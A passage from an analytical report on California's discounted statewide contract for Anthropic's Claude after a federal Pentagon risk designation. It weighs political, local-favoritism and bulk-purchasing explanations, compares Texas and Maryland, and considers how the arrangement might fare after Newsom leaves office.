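The December agreement with OpenAI is further evidence against a political challenge. California gave OpenAI, one of the companies that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon, a statewide contract with a 50% discount. A governor choosing suppliers to challenge Hegseth would probably have left OpenAI out.

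A milder political explanation is more convincing. In *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*, Chakraborty (2026) presented the purchase as the latest step in an effort to make California a testing ground for AI in government. Newsom could pursue that ambition with any leading AI company, and it would help him in a presidential campaign even if voters had never heard of the Pentagon's label.

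The purchase also helped a local business, which may be another reason for it. Newsom's office stressed that Anthropic is Californian, and the company gained a prominent public customer while it was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, so the December agreement does not count against this explanation as it does against the first. But so many leading AI companies are in California that a state choosing only on quality would often buy from a local one. A comparable discount deal with an out-of-state supplier such as Microsoft would better test whether the state favors local companies.

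The simplest explanation is that California wanted a bulk discount on software its agencies were already buying. CDT had been planning central AI contracts since 2025, and such contracts did not require Newsom to have a view on the Pentagon.

The contract was probably an ordinary purchase, and politics explains some of the publicity. Purchasing staff at CDT ran the competition, while the governor's office decided how to present the result. The state could settle much of the remaining doubt by publishing its comparison of the offers. If Anthropic's offer ranked first on price and quality, there would be little need for other explanations. If a competitor's offer ranked higher, the case for favoritism would be much stronger.

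### Other states

Texas, like California, was willing to work with Anthropic after March. It joined the cyber defense program that the company launched in June, accepting Anthropic's help while the § 4713 designation was in force. Texas has a Republican governor, so its participation makes it harder to treat cooperation with the company as a Democratic cause.

Joining that program is a smaller step than negotiating a statewide contract for everyday work. Maryland's deal for Claude is more like California's, but it dates from 2025, before the label, so it cannot show what Maryland thought of the label.

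These cases are too few to show how most states reacted. Since the label did not apply to purchases with state money, many states did not need to make a formal decision. A state could have renewed a Claude subscription in April, or let one lapse, without announcing it.

Governors of other states who trusted Hegseth's judgment could also have told their agencies to avoid Claude, just as Newsom encouraged California's agencies to use it. If a governor meant to punish Anthropic's speech, the company could have challenged the order under the First Amendment, which also binds states. But a state could have defended the order much more easily if it simply preferred a supplier with fewer restrictions or worried about relying on a company in a long fight with the federal government.

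### After Newsom

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and it is unclear whether the next governor will keep his approach. Executive Order N-5-26 is easier to undo than the Claude contract. A governor can normally revoke a predecessor's executive order by issuing a new one, and revoking N-5-26 would end the duty to review new federal risk labels.

The contract does not depend on that order. If it runs for the three years CDT planned, agencies could keep ordering Claude at the agreed discount until mid-2029, well into the next governor's term. The state never promised to buy a set number of seats, so a governor who disliked the arrangement could discourage new orders without cancelling anything. Even with a governor's support, agencies would still have to be persuaded that Claude was worth paying for, now that they can get ChatGPT through the same portal.
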